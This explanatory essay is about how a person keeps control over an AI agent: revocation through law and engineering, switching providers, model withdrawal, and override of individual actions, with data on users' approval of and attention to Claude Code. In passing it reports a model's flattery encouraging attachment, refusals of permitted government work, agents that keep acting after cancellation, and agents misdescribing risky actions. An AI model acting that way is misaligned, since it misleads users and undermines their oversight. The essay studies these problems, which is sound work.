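Legislators could also stop people from giving up the right to revoke. Most entitlements fall under a property rule, so their holders can sell them. Others, such as a person's organs, fall under an inalienability rule, so nobody can sell them. In *Limited Inalienability Rules*, Porat and Sugarman (2019) propose a limited inalienability rule that falls between these two. The holder may transfer her entitlement, but she keeps a right to revoke the transfer later without penalty, and she can't give up that right. Porat and Sugarman show that a few entitlements already work this way and suggest extending the rule to others.

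If such a rule covered AI agents, Ruth could only lend her power, not give it away, which in medieval terms is a *concessio*. She would also be better protected than an ordinary principal, who may owe damages for revoking early.

The drawback is that other people sometimes have good reason to want a commitment. Hunt would hardly have lent money on the security of a power that Rousmanier could cancel at any time. If the rule covered loans like Hunt's, some borrowers would pay more or get no loan at all. Porat and Sugarman defend their rule as a sensible compromise on many occasions, but not all. It seems best suited to delegations in which a mistake could be serious and nobody else has paid for a promise that the delegation will last. Even then, it guarantees only a legal right, which practical barriers can make unusable.

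### Turning the legal power into engineering

When a principal revokes a human agent's authority, the agent usually learns of it and has reason to stop, since he may be liable for anything he does afterwards. Software has no such reason. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, argue against applying agency law directly to AI agents. They suggest treating the law as a specification, a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet, and then looking for software designs that meet it.

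Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, set out what such a specification might require for revocation. They ask who should decide whether a person may let an AI agent operate her account on a digital platform, such as a shop or a messaging service. They define a delegation right as an account holder's right to authorise an automated proxy, subject to four limits. She must be able to revoke the authority, the account must remain hers, the agent may do only what she is already allowed to do, and the right covers how she uses the account without expanding what she may do with it. Zhang and Xu think that delegation without revocation starts to look like handing over the account.

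In Zhang and Xu's scheme, Ruth could end the agent's authority and keep her account. Revoking that authority would cancel the agent's active credentials, stop any pending automated actions and, where such duties apply, trigger deletion of her data or limits on keeping it. A provider whose agent ignored a revocation would be responsible for the result. Zhang and Xu also want separate permission for each kind of task and extra confirmation for high-risk actions such as irreversible transfers, which would leave fewer problems to fix after a revocation.

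Zhang and Xu compare three arrangements in an economic model. If platforms can ban agents at will, users and agent companies invest too little in setting agents up, because a platform could ban them afterward. If users have an unconditional right to delegate, agent companies spend too little on safety, because other people bear part of the harm. In the third arrangement, a platform may not refuse an agent merely for being automated if the agent meets a certified safety standard. This arrangement gave better overall results than either of the others in 13 of 14 versions of the model. Zhang and Xu chose the model's numbers to illustrate the mechanism, so the result is not evidence of how much certification would help in any real market.

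In their first arrangement, Ruth also isn't the only one who can end her delegation. If her bank can ban her agent at any time without giving a reason, her delegated capacity depends on the bank's goodwill, however well her own cancel button works. A protected right to delegate would make her less dependent on that goodwill, but it wouldn't make the agent stop when she wanted it to.

### Why cancelling the agent is not enough

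Ruth's cancel button would most likely start by revoking tokens. Many services use a standard called OAuth to let a program into a user's account without her password. The program gets a token, a digital pass that lists what it may do. Ibrahim and Li (2026) point out in *Overlaying Governance* that a token's contents stay fixed after it is issued, and that OAuth works poorly for agents that hand parts of a task to other agents. Each sub-agent may need another token nested inside the last.

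They propose keeping a live graph recording who has delegated what to whom. Each time an agent tries to act, the system checks that a valid chain of permission leads back to the user. The permission can carry conditions, such as expiring after ten seconds. If Ruth removes the first link in the chain, every later check that depends on it should fail, including checks on sub-agents she has never heard of.

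Revocation works only if services check authority at the right time. In *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, Bucci and Lu warn that a system which checks authority only at login may let an agent keep acting after the user has revoked its authority. They recommend checking when an action takes place and refusing the action if the check can't be completed. Even then, they write, a revocation and an action can happen at the same moment, so the parties need a rule for actions already under way.

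Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, explain why even a careful user can think an agent has stopped when it hasn't. Cancellation is only a request in two widely used standards, the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools, and Agent2Agent, which connects agents to one another. An acknowledgement shows that a service has received the request, not that the work has ended. Other programs may keep running on the agent's behalf after its own program has closed, and a service that accepted an instruction before a token was revoked may never check the token again. Ruth could confirm that her request was acknowledged, the program closed and the token revoked, and a queued message could still trigger a payment an hour later.

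Revoking an agent's authority shouldn't shut down everything the agent touched. Suppose Ruth shares a workshop with another tuner, and each of them has separately authorised the same sub-agent to pay the electricity bill. Ruth's revocation shouldn't stop the sub-agent from paying the bill on the other tuner's behalf.

### Cutting the root and fencing the exits

Zhu and Wang's method is meant to establish that one original grant of authority, which they call a root, can no longer cause anything new to happen. They call this state root-scoped quiescence, and it allows the rest of the system to remain active.

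The procedure starts with a permanent record that retires Ruth's grant. After that, nobody can use the grant to create a new token, appoint a sub-agent or widen an existing permission. The record also contains a fixed list of the services her old authority could reach and the messages already in transit between them.

Revoking a grant doesn't stop work that was authorised earlier. To stop that work, each service whose actions have real effects, such as a bank, starts refusing any action that relies on the revoked grant. Services learn of the revocation at different times, so one may still accept an action after the grant is revoked. It must then issue a receipt showing which action it accepted and when.

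Each service then signs a report of what has happened to every task, token and reservation that depended on the old grant. The report also lists the messages the service has sent and received, and each message sent must match exactly one record showing that it was accepted, refused or allowed to expire. Without this check, two services could both correctly report that they had nothing left to do while a message was still in transit between them.

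Shared work can continue only if it formally switches to another person's authority. The sub-agent could keep paying the workshop's electricity bill if the other tuner's permission was enough by itself, but would have to stop if the payment needed permission from both tuners.

The method gives one of three final answers. "Quiescent" means the records prove that the old grant can do nothing new, "not quiescent" means they show that something is still live, and "indeterminate" means some evidence is missing. A service's failure to reply in time can't turn an uncertain answer into a positive one. Zhu and Wang prove that the method never wrongly certifies quiescence under nine assumptions, including that every relevant action passes through a service with a working fence. They also prove that if a service neither lists its unfinished work nor puts up a fence, no method that relies on everyone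 else's records can always give the right answer.

They tested a version of the method on 17 cases they had specified in advance. In the central comparison, a separate program scheduled an action, acknowledged a request to cancel it, and then tried to carry it out anyway.

| What happened after the action was scheduled | Runs | Late action |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation only | 2 | Accepted in both |
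| Cancellation and a cut, but no fence | 1 | Accepted |
| Cancellation, a cut and a fence | 2 | Refused in both |
| Cut and fence, then a restart of the system | 1 | Refused |
| Cut and fence, with a program that had loaded the old records | 1 | Refused |

Only the intervention changed across the first three rows, so the comparison shows that the fence stopped the late action. Two other cases, in which a fence or a service's records were missing, were indeterminate. All 17 cases ended as Zhu and Wang had specified, and a second, separately written program confirmed every result. It also rejected all 44 records that Zhu and Wang had altered to hide an error.

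The numbers are small, but a single action accepted after an acknowledged cancellation is enough to show that the acknowledgment doesn't guarantee actions will stop. The larger limitation is that the tests ran locally, used harmless test records instead of payments, and involved no real bank or agent company. They show that the design works when every participant follows it, but not how many companies would put up a fence for Ruth.

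### Ruth revokes at noon

Suppose Ruth decides to stop using her agent and presses the provider's cancel button at noon. At 11:50 the agent had told the bank to pay £900 to a supplier of piano strings at three o'clock. At 11:55 it had asked a sub-agent run by another company to negotiate the renewal of her van insurance.

The provider revokes the permission she gave the agent and cancels its tokens. The agent can no longer log in to her bank, read her letters or appoint anyone else. If nothing more happens, the £900 will still leave her account at three, because the bank accepted the instruction before noon and may not check the token again.

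The bank learns of the revocation and starts blocking payments under the delegation at 12:01. Whether this payment goes through depends on when the bank treats it as final, which is set by a rule Ruth has probably never read. If the bank makes its last check at three, it stops the payment. If it made its last check when it accepted the instruction at 11:50, the payment goes through, and the most Ruth can expect is a receipt that explains why.

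The sub-agent has its own token from its own company. Thirty seconds after noon, before either that company or the insurer learns of the revocation, the sub-agent accepts the insurer's offer. Under the Utah statute, someone who acts in good faith under a power of attorney, without actual knowledge that it has ended, still binds the person who made it. Courts might not treat Ruth's sign-up with a software provider as a power of attorney, but if they applied a similar rule, she would have a new insurance policy.

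Ruth therefore needs to tell people. DeMott explains that an agent can bind a principal if it reasonably appears to a third party to be acting within its authority. The insurer has dealt with Ruth's agent for a year and has no reason to think anything has changed. The international contract principles in UNIDROIT's *Chapter 2* likewise separate the relationship between principal and agent from the effects on third parties. Even if Ruth's agreement with the provider ended at noon, she should still write to the bank, the insurer, her landlord and any customer whose letters the agent used to answer.

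The year of correspondence is still on the provider's servers. Before asking the provider to delete it, Ruth should copy anything she needs, including the insurance documents and the agent's record of what it did in her name. Under Zhang and Xu's proposal, once she asks, the provider would have to delete her credentials and, where applicable, the rest of her data. If she can identify the sub-agent's company, she should ask it to do the same.

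By one o'clock she wants to know whether the delegation is over. She could find out using Zhu and Wang's method if the bank, the insurer and both agent companies had all put up fences and returned complete records. If the sub-agent's company doesn't reply, the answer is indeterminate. She may have ended the delegation completely, but if she hasn't, she might not find out until she gets a bill.

Under common law, Ruth can revoke a human agent's authority by herself, even if doing so breaches a contract, but to end a software agent's authority she needs the cooperation of every company it has dealt with. If any of those companies can ignore her without consequence, her power to revoke depends partly on that company's goodwill.

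### What revocation cannot undo

Zhu and Wang's certificate covers only new actions. A payment that the bank accepted before its fence went up may still go through, and the certificate does not recover the money. It also cannot undo work the supplier has already done, such as cutting strings to length for one of Ruth's pianos. Ruth may be able to return goods or cancel a contract, but that depends on the supplier's terms and consumer law, whoever placed the order.

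Revocation also cannot erase what others have already learned. The provider can delete Ruth's letters, but if the sub-agent told the insurer the highest price she was willing to pay, the insurer will still know it next year.

Corliss's power to revoke was about as complete as one can be, but it did not reach payments already made. Holmes described it as a right to stop a payment before it took place, and wrote that once Corliss had failed to exercise that right, the income became fully his wife's. Corliss could have abolished the trust in 1925, but that would not have returned the money she received in 1924.

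Revocation protects a delegator best when her delegate makes many small decisions. If Ruth's agent moves her savings into a bad fund on Monday and she notices on Wednesday, she loses a few days' interest and can prevent every later mistake by revoking the agent's authority. Revocation is much less protective when a single act matters more than all the rest. If the agent sold Ruth's grandmother's piano on Monday, revoking its authority on Wednesday would not get the piano back.

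## Switching to another provider

Unlike revocation, exit lets Ruth keep the service she signed up for. Her current provider also has a reason to look after her, because she could move to another.

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people can respond when a company, club or government they depend on gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change it by complaining, organising or voting, which he called voice. When customers leave, a company can see from its falling income that something is wrong, but it has to work out what. A complaint identifies the problem, but it takes effort to make and is easy to ignore.

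Exit can protect customers who never use it. A company usually can't tell which customers are about to leave, so it has to offer everyone terms good enough to keep those who might. Ruth hasn't compared agents since she signed up, but she benefits if a tenth of her provider's customers compare them every month. Hirschman thought a company did best with a mixture of alert and inert customers, because the early departure of alert customers warns it of trouble while payments from the inert ones give it time to recover.

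This protection is weaker if the company can tell which customers are likely to leave. An AI provider whose agent reads Ruth's letters could work out that she hates changing anything, and keep its best offers for people who seem more likely to switch.

Exit also puts no pressure on a company that doesn't mind losing customers. Hirschman developed his theory to explain why Nigeria's state railway served its customers badly even though lorries competed with it for freight. He concluded that the lorries had made matters worse by drawing off the customers who would otherwise have complained loudest. The railway hardly missed their money because it could rely on public funds. Ruth's provider might be in a similar position for a while if it relied on investors' money rather than subscriptions.

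Hirschman didn't think easier exit was always better, because the people who care most about quality tend to leave first, and the provider then stops hearing their complaints. But a complaint from someone who can't leave has little influence. Complaints tend to work best when customers could leave but would rather stay, so he saw a use for loyalty, which leads customers to put off leaving and complain harder in the meantime.

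### Bargains first, higher prices later

A switching cost is the money, time or trouble it takes a customer to change supplier. Klemperer's *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (2005) briefly surveys the economics. *Co-ordination and Lock-in*, a much longer survey by Farrell and Klemperer, describes how suppliers compete for new customers with introductory offers and price wars, because they expect to profit later from customers who find it hard to leave.

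Suppose Ruth will use an agent for two years, and the service is worth at least £300 a year to her. Any provider would spend £100 a year to serve her. Switching providers after the first year would take time and trouble that she values at £60.

In the second year, a rival would charge Ruth £100, since a lower price would lose money with no later year in which to recover it. With the £60 of trouble, moving would cost her £160, so her existing provider can charge almost that much and still keep her, making £60 that year. In the first year, Ruth isn't tied to any provider, and they all know that whoever signs her up will make that £60 later, so they undercut one another until the price reaches £40.

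| | No switching cost | Switching cost of £60 | Switching cost of £150, no price below zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-year price | £100 | £40 | £0 |
| Second-year price | £100 | £160 | £250 |
| Ruth's total payment | £200 | £200 | £250 |
| Provider's total profit | £0 | £0 | £50 |

With a switching cost of £60, Ruth pays no more over the two years than she would with none (ignoring interest). Farrell and Klemperer accept that competition for new customers can make up for weak competition later, and can even be fiercer than ordinary competition. But it doesn't always make up for it. With a switching cost of £150, providers would have to pay Ruth £50 to join to compete away their later profit. If none offers more than a free first year, she ends up £50 worse off.

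Switching costs also keep customers with a supplier whose product is worth less to them than a rival's. If a rival offered an agent worth £50 a year more to Ruth than her own, she would stay, because moving would cost her £60.

The second year matters more to the question of ownership than the total does. By then the provider can charge £60 too much, or let the service get worse by the same amount, and Ruth will put up with it. The first-year discount may be fair payment for that, but it doesn't give her any control back.

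### What ties a user to an AI provider

Over a year, Ruth's agent has built up a memory of her customers, her dislikes and how she wants her letters to sound. She has corrected the way it chases late payers until it works. It has access to her bank, her insurer and her email. She has learned how to phrase a request and where the agent tends to make mistakes. She may also have grown fond of it.

Memory is now the easiest of these to move. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* explains how users of its assistant, Claude, can import memories from other AI providers or export their own. Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* explains how Gemini users can upload their whole chat history from ChatGPT or Claude, which may take up to a day. Engadget's *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information* says that moving this saved context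 is the main challenge in going from ChatGPT to Claude, since there isn't much new to learn.

Willison (2026), a software developer, noted that Claude's import feature is a prompt that the user pastes into the old assistant. It tells the assistant to list everything it has stored, omit nothing and confirm whether the list is complete. But Ruth would then be relying on the agent she was leaving for a full account of what it had stored about her. A downloaded file of her chats would at least give her something to check the list against.

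| Tie | What Ruth can take with her | What she must rebuild or give up |
|---|---|---|
| Stored memory | A list of remembered facts, and often her chat history | Anything the old agent leaves off the list |
| Tuned workflows | Her written instructions | Adjustments that suited the old model and may not suit the new one |
| Connected accounts | The accounts themselves | The agent's permission to use them, firm by firm |
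| Learned habits | A general knack for giving instructions | Her sense of where this particular agent goes wrong |
| Attachment | Perhaps a similar tone, through style settings | The manner she had grown used to |

AI companies had an obvious reason to build the import tools, since each wants the others' customers. The tools help most with a chat assistant, which mainly needs information about its user. Ruth's agent also acts for her at a dozen firms. No import tool transfers its permissions, so she would have to grant a dozen new ones and cancel a dozen old ones herself.

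### What regulators have done

Regulators have examined switching most closely in cloud computing, where businesses rent storage and computing power over the internet. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) finished an investigation of that market in July 2025. Data Centre Review's *AWS, Microsoft to face competition probe* (2025) reports that the CMA found Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft each took between 30% and 40% of UK cloud spending, in a market worth £10.5 billion in 2024. The CMA linked their dominance partly to high switching costs, such as the "egress fees" customers pay to move their data out. Many of these customers have technical staff and lawyers, and a self-employed person without either is unlikely to find switching easier.

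The CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* recommended that the authority prioritise investigating whether to give Amazon and Microsoft "strategic market status", a designation under its digital markets powers. In March 2026 the CMA instead accepted non-binding commitments from both companies on egress fees and on making their products work with those of other providers, according to Tech Policy Press. It also announced an investigation into Microsoft's business software, but not one into Amazon. Computer Weekly's *CMA to launch strategic market status investigation into Microsoft* said the Microsoft investigation would begin in May.

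The Stack reports that AWS now lets UK customers move data out free of charge when they switch even a single service. Microsoft had already dropped the fees for customers changing clouds, and in the UK it has also dropped them for data sent over its own network. The commitments aren't binding, so customers' cheaper exit depends partly on the goodwill of the companies they want to leave. The threat of another investigation gives those companies a reason to keep their word, much as the threat of dismissal does for a solicitor.

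The European Union has gone further and made switching a legal right under its Data Act, which has applied since September 2025. According to Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Why cloud service providers should review their contracts*, the act covers providers anywhere in the world that serve EU customers and will ban switching charges from 12 January 2027. Lawmakers wrote these rules with cloud services in mind, so it isn't clear how far they apply to an agent like Ruth's. As a British customer, she wouldn't benefit from them directly.

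Even customers the rules clearly cover may get less than they expect. The law firm Taylor Wessing thinks that, outside basic computing infrastructure, the old provider doesn't have to make sure exported data works at the new one. Another firm, Greenberg Traurig, points out that nobody has settled whether a customer can end a fixed-term contract early or can only move her data. If she can only move her data, she could still owe the old provider its fees until the contract runs out.

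The rules may also become looser. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of changes called the Digital Omnibus. Simmons & Simmons' *Regulating Data* (2026) describes it as one of the most contested of its kind. According to Taylor Wessing, it would exempt many custom-made services under contracts from before 12 September 2025, but not from the phasing out of charges. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that member states had agreed their position. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that they must next negotiate with the other EU institutions, so the exemptions could still change.

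### When the provider takes the model away

Portability rules help customers who want to leave a provider, but they do less for those who want to stay when the provider withdraws what they were using.

When OpenAI launched its GPT-5 model in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. So many paying customers objected that the company restored it within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. Only paying subscribers got the model back, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT in about two weeks.

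When it announced GPT-4o's retirement, OpenAI (2026) said some subscribers had wanted more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to a newer model, and preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. The company had used their feedback to shape GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and thought these replacements were now good enough. It said only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day, and retiring it would let the company concentrate on the models most people used. It acknowledged that some users would find the loss frustrating.

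To the users who objected, a newer model with a warmth setting was a different thing from GPT-4o. The Decoder writes that some had become attached to GPT-4o, which was known for its people-pleasing manner. If the model's flattery helped create that attachment, their preference for it is weaker evidence of what they wanted independently of its influence. The 0.1% figure may understate the demand. If OpenAI counted all its users, the total includes everyone on a free account, who could no longer choose GPT-4o.

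The replacements were not permanent either. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March, less than a month after GPT-4o, according to its page *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. The same page says that the retired models remain available through the company's API, which developers use to build their own programs. A user with some technical help could still reach GPT-4o that way, but only for as long as OpenAI kept offering it there.

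Complaining to the company, which Hirschman calls voice, worked for these users in August but failed in February. Exit was never much use to them because, although they could leave OpenAI whenever they liked, no other company could supply GPT-4o.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, raised the concern that a provider might withdraw a model from an army. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the history. The department had used Claude Gov, Anthropic's models for national security work, since March 2025. The terms of use prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025 the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions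 but kept those two.

The department held that a private supplier should not restrict the armed forces more than the law does. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations. His under secretary, Emil Michael, warned in a memo that the company might disable its model or change its behaviour during a war. Michael also said Anthropic's leaders had told the department it would have to call them in real time to ask for an exception to one of the two limits. If so, the department would have depended on Anthropic's goodwill for those uses.

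Anthropic held that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that the law had not caught up with what AI makes possible in surveillance. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that these two exceptions concerned broad areas of use and that operational decisions belonged to the military. He offered to keep supplying the models at nominal cost for as long as the department needed to switch to another provider.

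In the end the customer left. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Defense Department and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk and told military contractors to stop doing business with it. If his order had stood, contractors with no complaint about Claude would have lost it because of a dispute they had no part in.

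The courts have disagreed about who was right. In August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, and set aside the designation made under one law. In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under another law. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed it as ongoing in November.

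The California court's findings about the technology matter here whichever side wins. On evidence the government did not rebut, Anthropic could not "access, alter, or shut down" a model once the department had deployed it, and could not see what the department asked it. Only the contract limited how the department used the model. The department had a protection that ChatGPT's users lacked, because its provider could not access or change the copy it was running, but Anthropic could still decline to supply the next copy.

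A copy that nobody can switch off may also refuse a task because of how its developer trained it or the safeguards that come with it. In 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention met refusals when it used the ordinary commercial version of Claude. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found nothing to suggest malice, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. The agency still needed its provider's help to get the answers it wanted.

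### Whether rented power can be owned

Ruth sometimes hires a van to move a piano. If only one firm in town has a van with a piano lift, she can move pianos only as long as that firm is willing to serve her. If six firms have one and the first refuses, she can phone another. Her ability to move pianos is then fairly secure, although she has never owned a van.

By Pettit's standard, rented AI capacity can be a person's own in the same way, as long as she can get the same thing elsewhere without too much expense or trouble. But it is hard to decide what counts as the same thing. ChatGPT users who wanted help with spreadsheets kept that capacity when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, because other models could do it, but those who wanted to write stories with GPT-4o itself had that capacity only as long as OpenAI chose to provide it. This doesn't mean that OpenAI wronged them, since a company may be entitled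 to stop selling something. A contract guaranteeing a year's access would have made the capacity more securely theirs for that year.

Ruth could become less dependent by using an open-weight model. The developer of such a model publishes its weights, the numbers produced by training, so anyone with suitable equipment can download and run it. Once Ruth has a copy, the developer can't remove it, raise its price or replace it. If she runs it on her own computer, she also doesn't have to send her letters to an AI company.

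Ruth can benefit from an open-weight model without running it at home. Several hosting companies can offer the same model, so if one drops it, she can keep using it through another. Her written instructions should work much as before, and what she has learned about where the model goes wrong should still apply. GPT-4o's users had no such option. Even an unused copy on a hard drive could improve Ruth's position with her current provider, if the provider knows that enough of its customers have one.

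To run a model herself, Ruth would have to buy or rent equipment, keep it secure and fix it when it broke, and she already dislikes paperwork. A fixed copy also wouldn't improve. If it could do less than the agent she rents, she would be securing less capacity than she was worried about losing. Her bank could still refuse to deal with it.

She also can't tell from the weights what the model will do, so in that sense an open-weight model is still a black box. In the Anthropic case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model.

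### Faults that every provider shares

Hirschman noticed that competition can hide a fault that all the competitors have. Suppose three providers sell agents that all neglect to mention exit fees when they recommend a savings account. Each year, every provider loses a thousand annoyed customers and gains a thousand from the other two, so none sees its income fall or has much reason to fix the fault. The customers keep hoping that the next agent will be better, and they put effort into switching that they might have put into complaining together, whereas with only one provider they would at least have known where to complain.

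AI agents may be especially prone to this problem, because different companies can build on the same underlying model. Ruth could spend a weekend moving her agent's memory and reconnecting her accounts, then find that the new agent makes the same mistakes as the old one. An open-weight copy of that model would also make those mistakes, although somebody could at least try to retrain it.

Ruth can also exit by taking a task back herself. That works for her letters, provided she still knows how to write them. But no person can compare sixty banks every night. If every agent on the market overlooks the banks that don't pay for referrals, she must choose between a search that omits them and no search.

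## Overriding the delegate's actions

If every agent on the market overlooks banks that don't pay for referrals, Ruth can't solve the problem by switching agents. But she can still refuse to open an account her agent recommends. Override lets her correct individual actions by a delegate she otherwise wants to keep.

Suppose Ruth's agent is about to write to forty of her customers to say that tuning will cost £10 more from January. Ruth could insist on approving the letter before it goes out, stop the agent after it has written to twelve customers, or write to all forty afterwards to say that the old price still stands.

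Approval works only if the agent asks about the right actions, describes them accurately and waits for an answer. It can prevent an irreversible act, but it delays the agent's work. If a savings offer closes at midnight while Ruth is asleep, she misses it because the agent is still waiting for her answer.

Ruth can stop an action partway through only if she is watching, the action lasts long enough to interrupt, and her command reaches the program carrying out the action. Even then, a half-finished action can be worse than a finished one. Stopping partway here would leave twelve of her customers expecting the new price and the other twenty-eight expecting the old one.

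To reverse an action, Ruth has to find out about it and know what things were like before. She often also needs someone else's help, such as an insurer willing to cancel a new policy. Programmers can reverse changes more easily because version control software keeps earlier copies of their files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives this as a reason for letting Claude Code, the company's agent for writing software, edit files inside a project without asking.

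### Formal and real authority

A person may have the right to reject anything their agent proposes and still have little influence over what it does. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) calls the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over decisions "real authority". Shareholders, for example, have formal authority over a company's board, but the board may be strongly influenced by the top executives, who often approve whatever their divisions propose.

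In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior and a subordinate can carry out one of several projects or none. The projects look alike at first, and at least one is so bad that choosing blindly would be worse than doing nothing. Both put effort into learning what the projects are worth. The superior succeeds with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*.

If the superior succeeds, she picks the project she likes best, which is worth *B* to her. If only the subordinate succeeds, he proposes the project he likes best. That project is worth α*B* to her on average, where α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how far their interests agree. If neither succeeds, nothing happens. Her expected payoff is therefore

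*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B* − the cost of her effort.

When a subordinate proposes a project to an uninformed superior, she can reject it and get nothing, pick another project blindly and risk disaster, or accept it and get α*B* on average, where *B* is her gain from her own preferred project and α is the probability that his choice gives her the same gain. Accepting is best for her, even though she knows he chose the project to suit himself. She keeps the formal authority, but he has real authority whenever he is informed and she isn't. This happens with probability (1 − *E*)*e*, where *E* is the probability that she is informed and *e* is the probability that he is.

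Suppose Ruth looks into one in ten of her agent's investment decisions, and the agent finds a suitable fund nine times out of ten. Ruth then makes 10% of the decisions herself, the agent effectively makes 81%, and in the other 9% the money stays where it is.

Ruth may have good reason to check so few of the agent's decisions. Say the best fund for her would earn £100 and the agent's favourite would earn her £80 on average. If she doesn't look into a decision, she can expect £72, since the agent finds a fund only nine times out of ten. Looking into it would get her £100, but she may not want to give up an evening for the extra £28. If the agent improves until it always finds a fund and its favourites earn her £95 on average, looking gains her only £5. A better delegate can thus gain real authority without Ruth giving up any formal authority, because checking its decisions is no longer worth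 her time.

A superior overloaded with decisions has less time to learn about each one, so she approves many projects she would have turned down if she had studied them. Urgency also makes approval more likely. Aghion and Tirole point out that outside examiners who wait for the finished thesis before getting involved usually have to accept it.

Leaving a subordinate alone has an advantage in the model, because he puts more effort into finding good projects when his superior is less likely to overrule him. This is a weaker reason for Ruth to leave her agent alone, because software doesn't need such an incentive to work.

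The model also assumes that the superior knows how closely the subordinate's interests match hers. If Ruth's provider starts taking commissions from certain funds, α may fall without her knowing, and she will go on approving proposals she should now check. Her approval amounts to virtual control only if something would alert her to the change.

### Four steps to a successful override

For an override to work, Ruth must notice the action, judge correctly that it is harmful, act in time and give a command that takes effect. Her chance of success is the product of her chances of completing each step, given that she has completed the ones before it. The figures below are invented, but they show how Ruth can have the power to veto any action and still prevent little harm.

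| Step | Approval before | Stop during | Reversal after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth notices the action | 100% | 30% | 80% |
| She judges it correctly | 20% | 80% | 90% |
| She acts in time | 100% | 50% | 70% |
| Her command takes effect | 95% | 90% | 40% |
| **Harmful actions overridden** | **19%** | **11%** | **20%** |

The result can never be higher than the lowest figure in its column. Ruth stops about 11% of harmful actions. A stop button that always worked would raise that only to about 12%, while noticing twice as many harmful actions would raise it to about 22%. A provider that advertises a reliable stop button may therefore be improving the step where improvement helps least.

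If Ruth used all three methods and they failed independently of one another, she would override about 42% of harmful actions. In practice she would probably do worse, because the same problem can make more than one method fail. If the agent describes a risky fund as safe, she may approve the purchase, see no reason to stop it and then find nothing wrong with her statement.

She can also make the opposite mistake and block something harmless. If she rejected every proposal, she would prevent all the harm her agent could do, but she might as well not have an agent.

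### Approving 97% of requests

Claude Code can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Users may have stopped reading the requests, but careful users would also approve 97% if only 3% deserved refusal. Anthropic thinks most requests are probably for safe, routine commands.

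In an earlier study, Anthropic analyzed millions of interactions with Claude Code and with its models through the API to see how supervision changes with experience. As The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports, new users let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The share of turns in which users interrupted the agent also rose with experience, from about 5% to about 9%.

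Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy toward more selective supervision. New users approve each step, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

The figures don't rule out a lapse in supervision, though. Anthropic's account of the study, reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), notes that manual approval was the default setting, so some of the change may come from users adjusting the product to their taste. People who complete 750 sessions are also unusually keen users, who may have been more willing than others to trust the agent from the start. Many interruptions had nothing to do with preventing harm. In 32% of cases users were supplying technical context or corrections, and in 17% the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much.

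Claude Code stopped to ask questions during complex tasks more often than people interrupted it. These questions give users more chances to override the agent, but only when it recognises that it should ask.

How people handle plans is better evidence of selective supervision, because a user who disputes the plan but leaves the commands to the agent is still supervising it. According to Anthropic, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used an AI classifier to attribute the decisions in about 400,000 sessions to either the user or the agent. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it.

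To test whether people would catch a dangerous command, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after fifty or more requests.

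The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users and may have been less careful. The 13.6% figure is therefore a doubtful estimate of how often ordinary users would catch such a command. The decline during a session is stronger evidence, because testers who saw the dangerous command late had no more at stake than those who saw it early. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, report a similar problem at Cursor, a rival maker of coding tools, where people stop reading carefully after enough repeated requests.

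Both readings are probably right about different things. Users seem to supervise plans selectively, while their attention to individual commands seems to lapse. This works well unless the agent does something harmful that wasn't in the plan.

### Giving the veto to software

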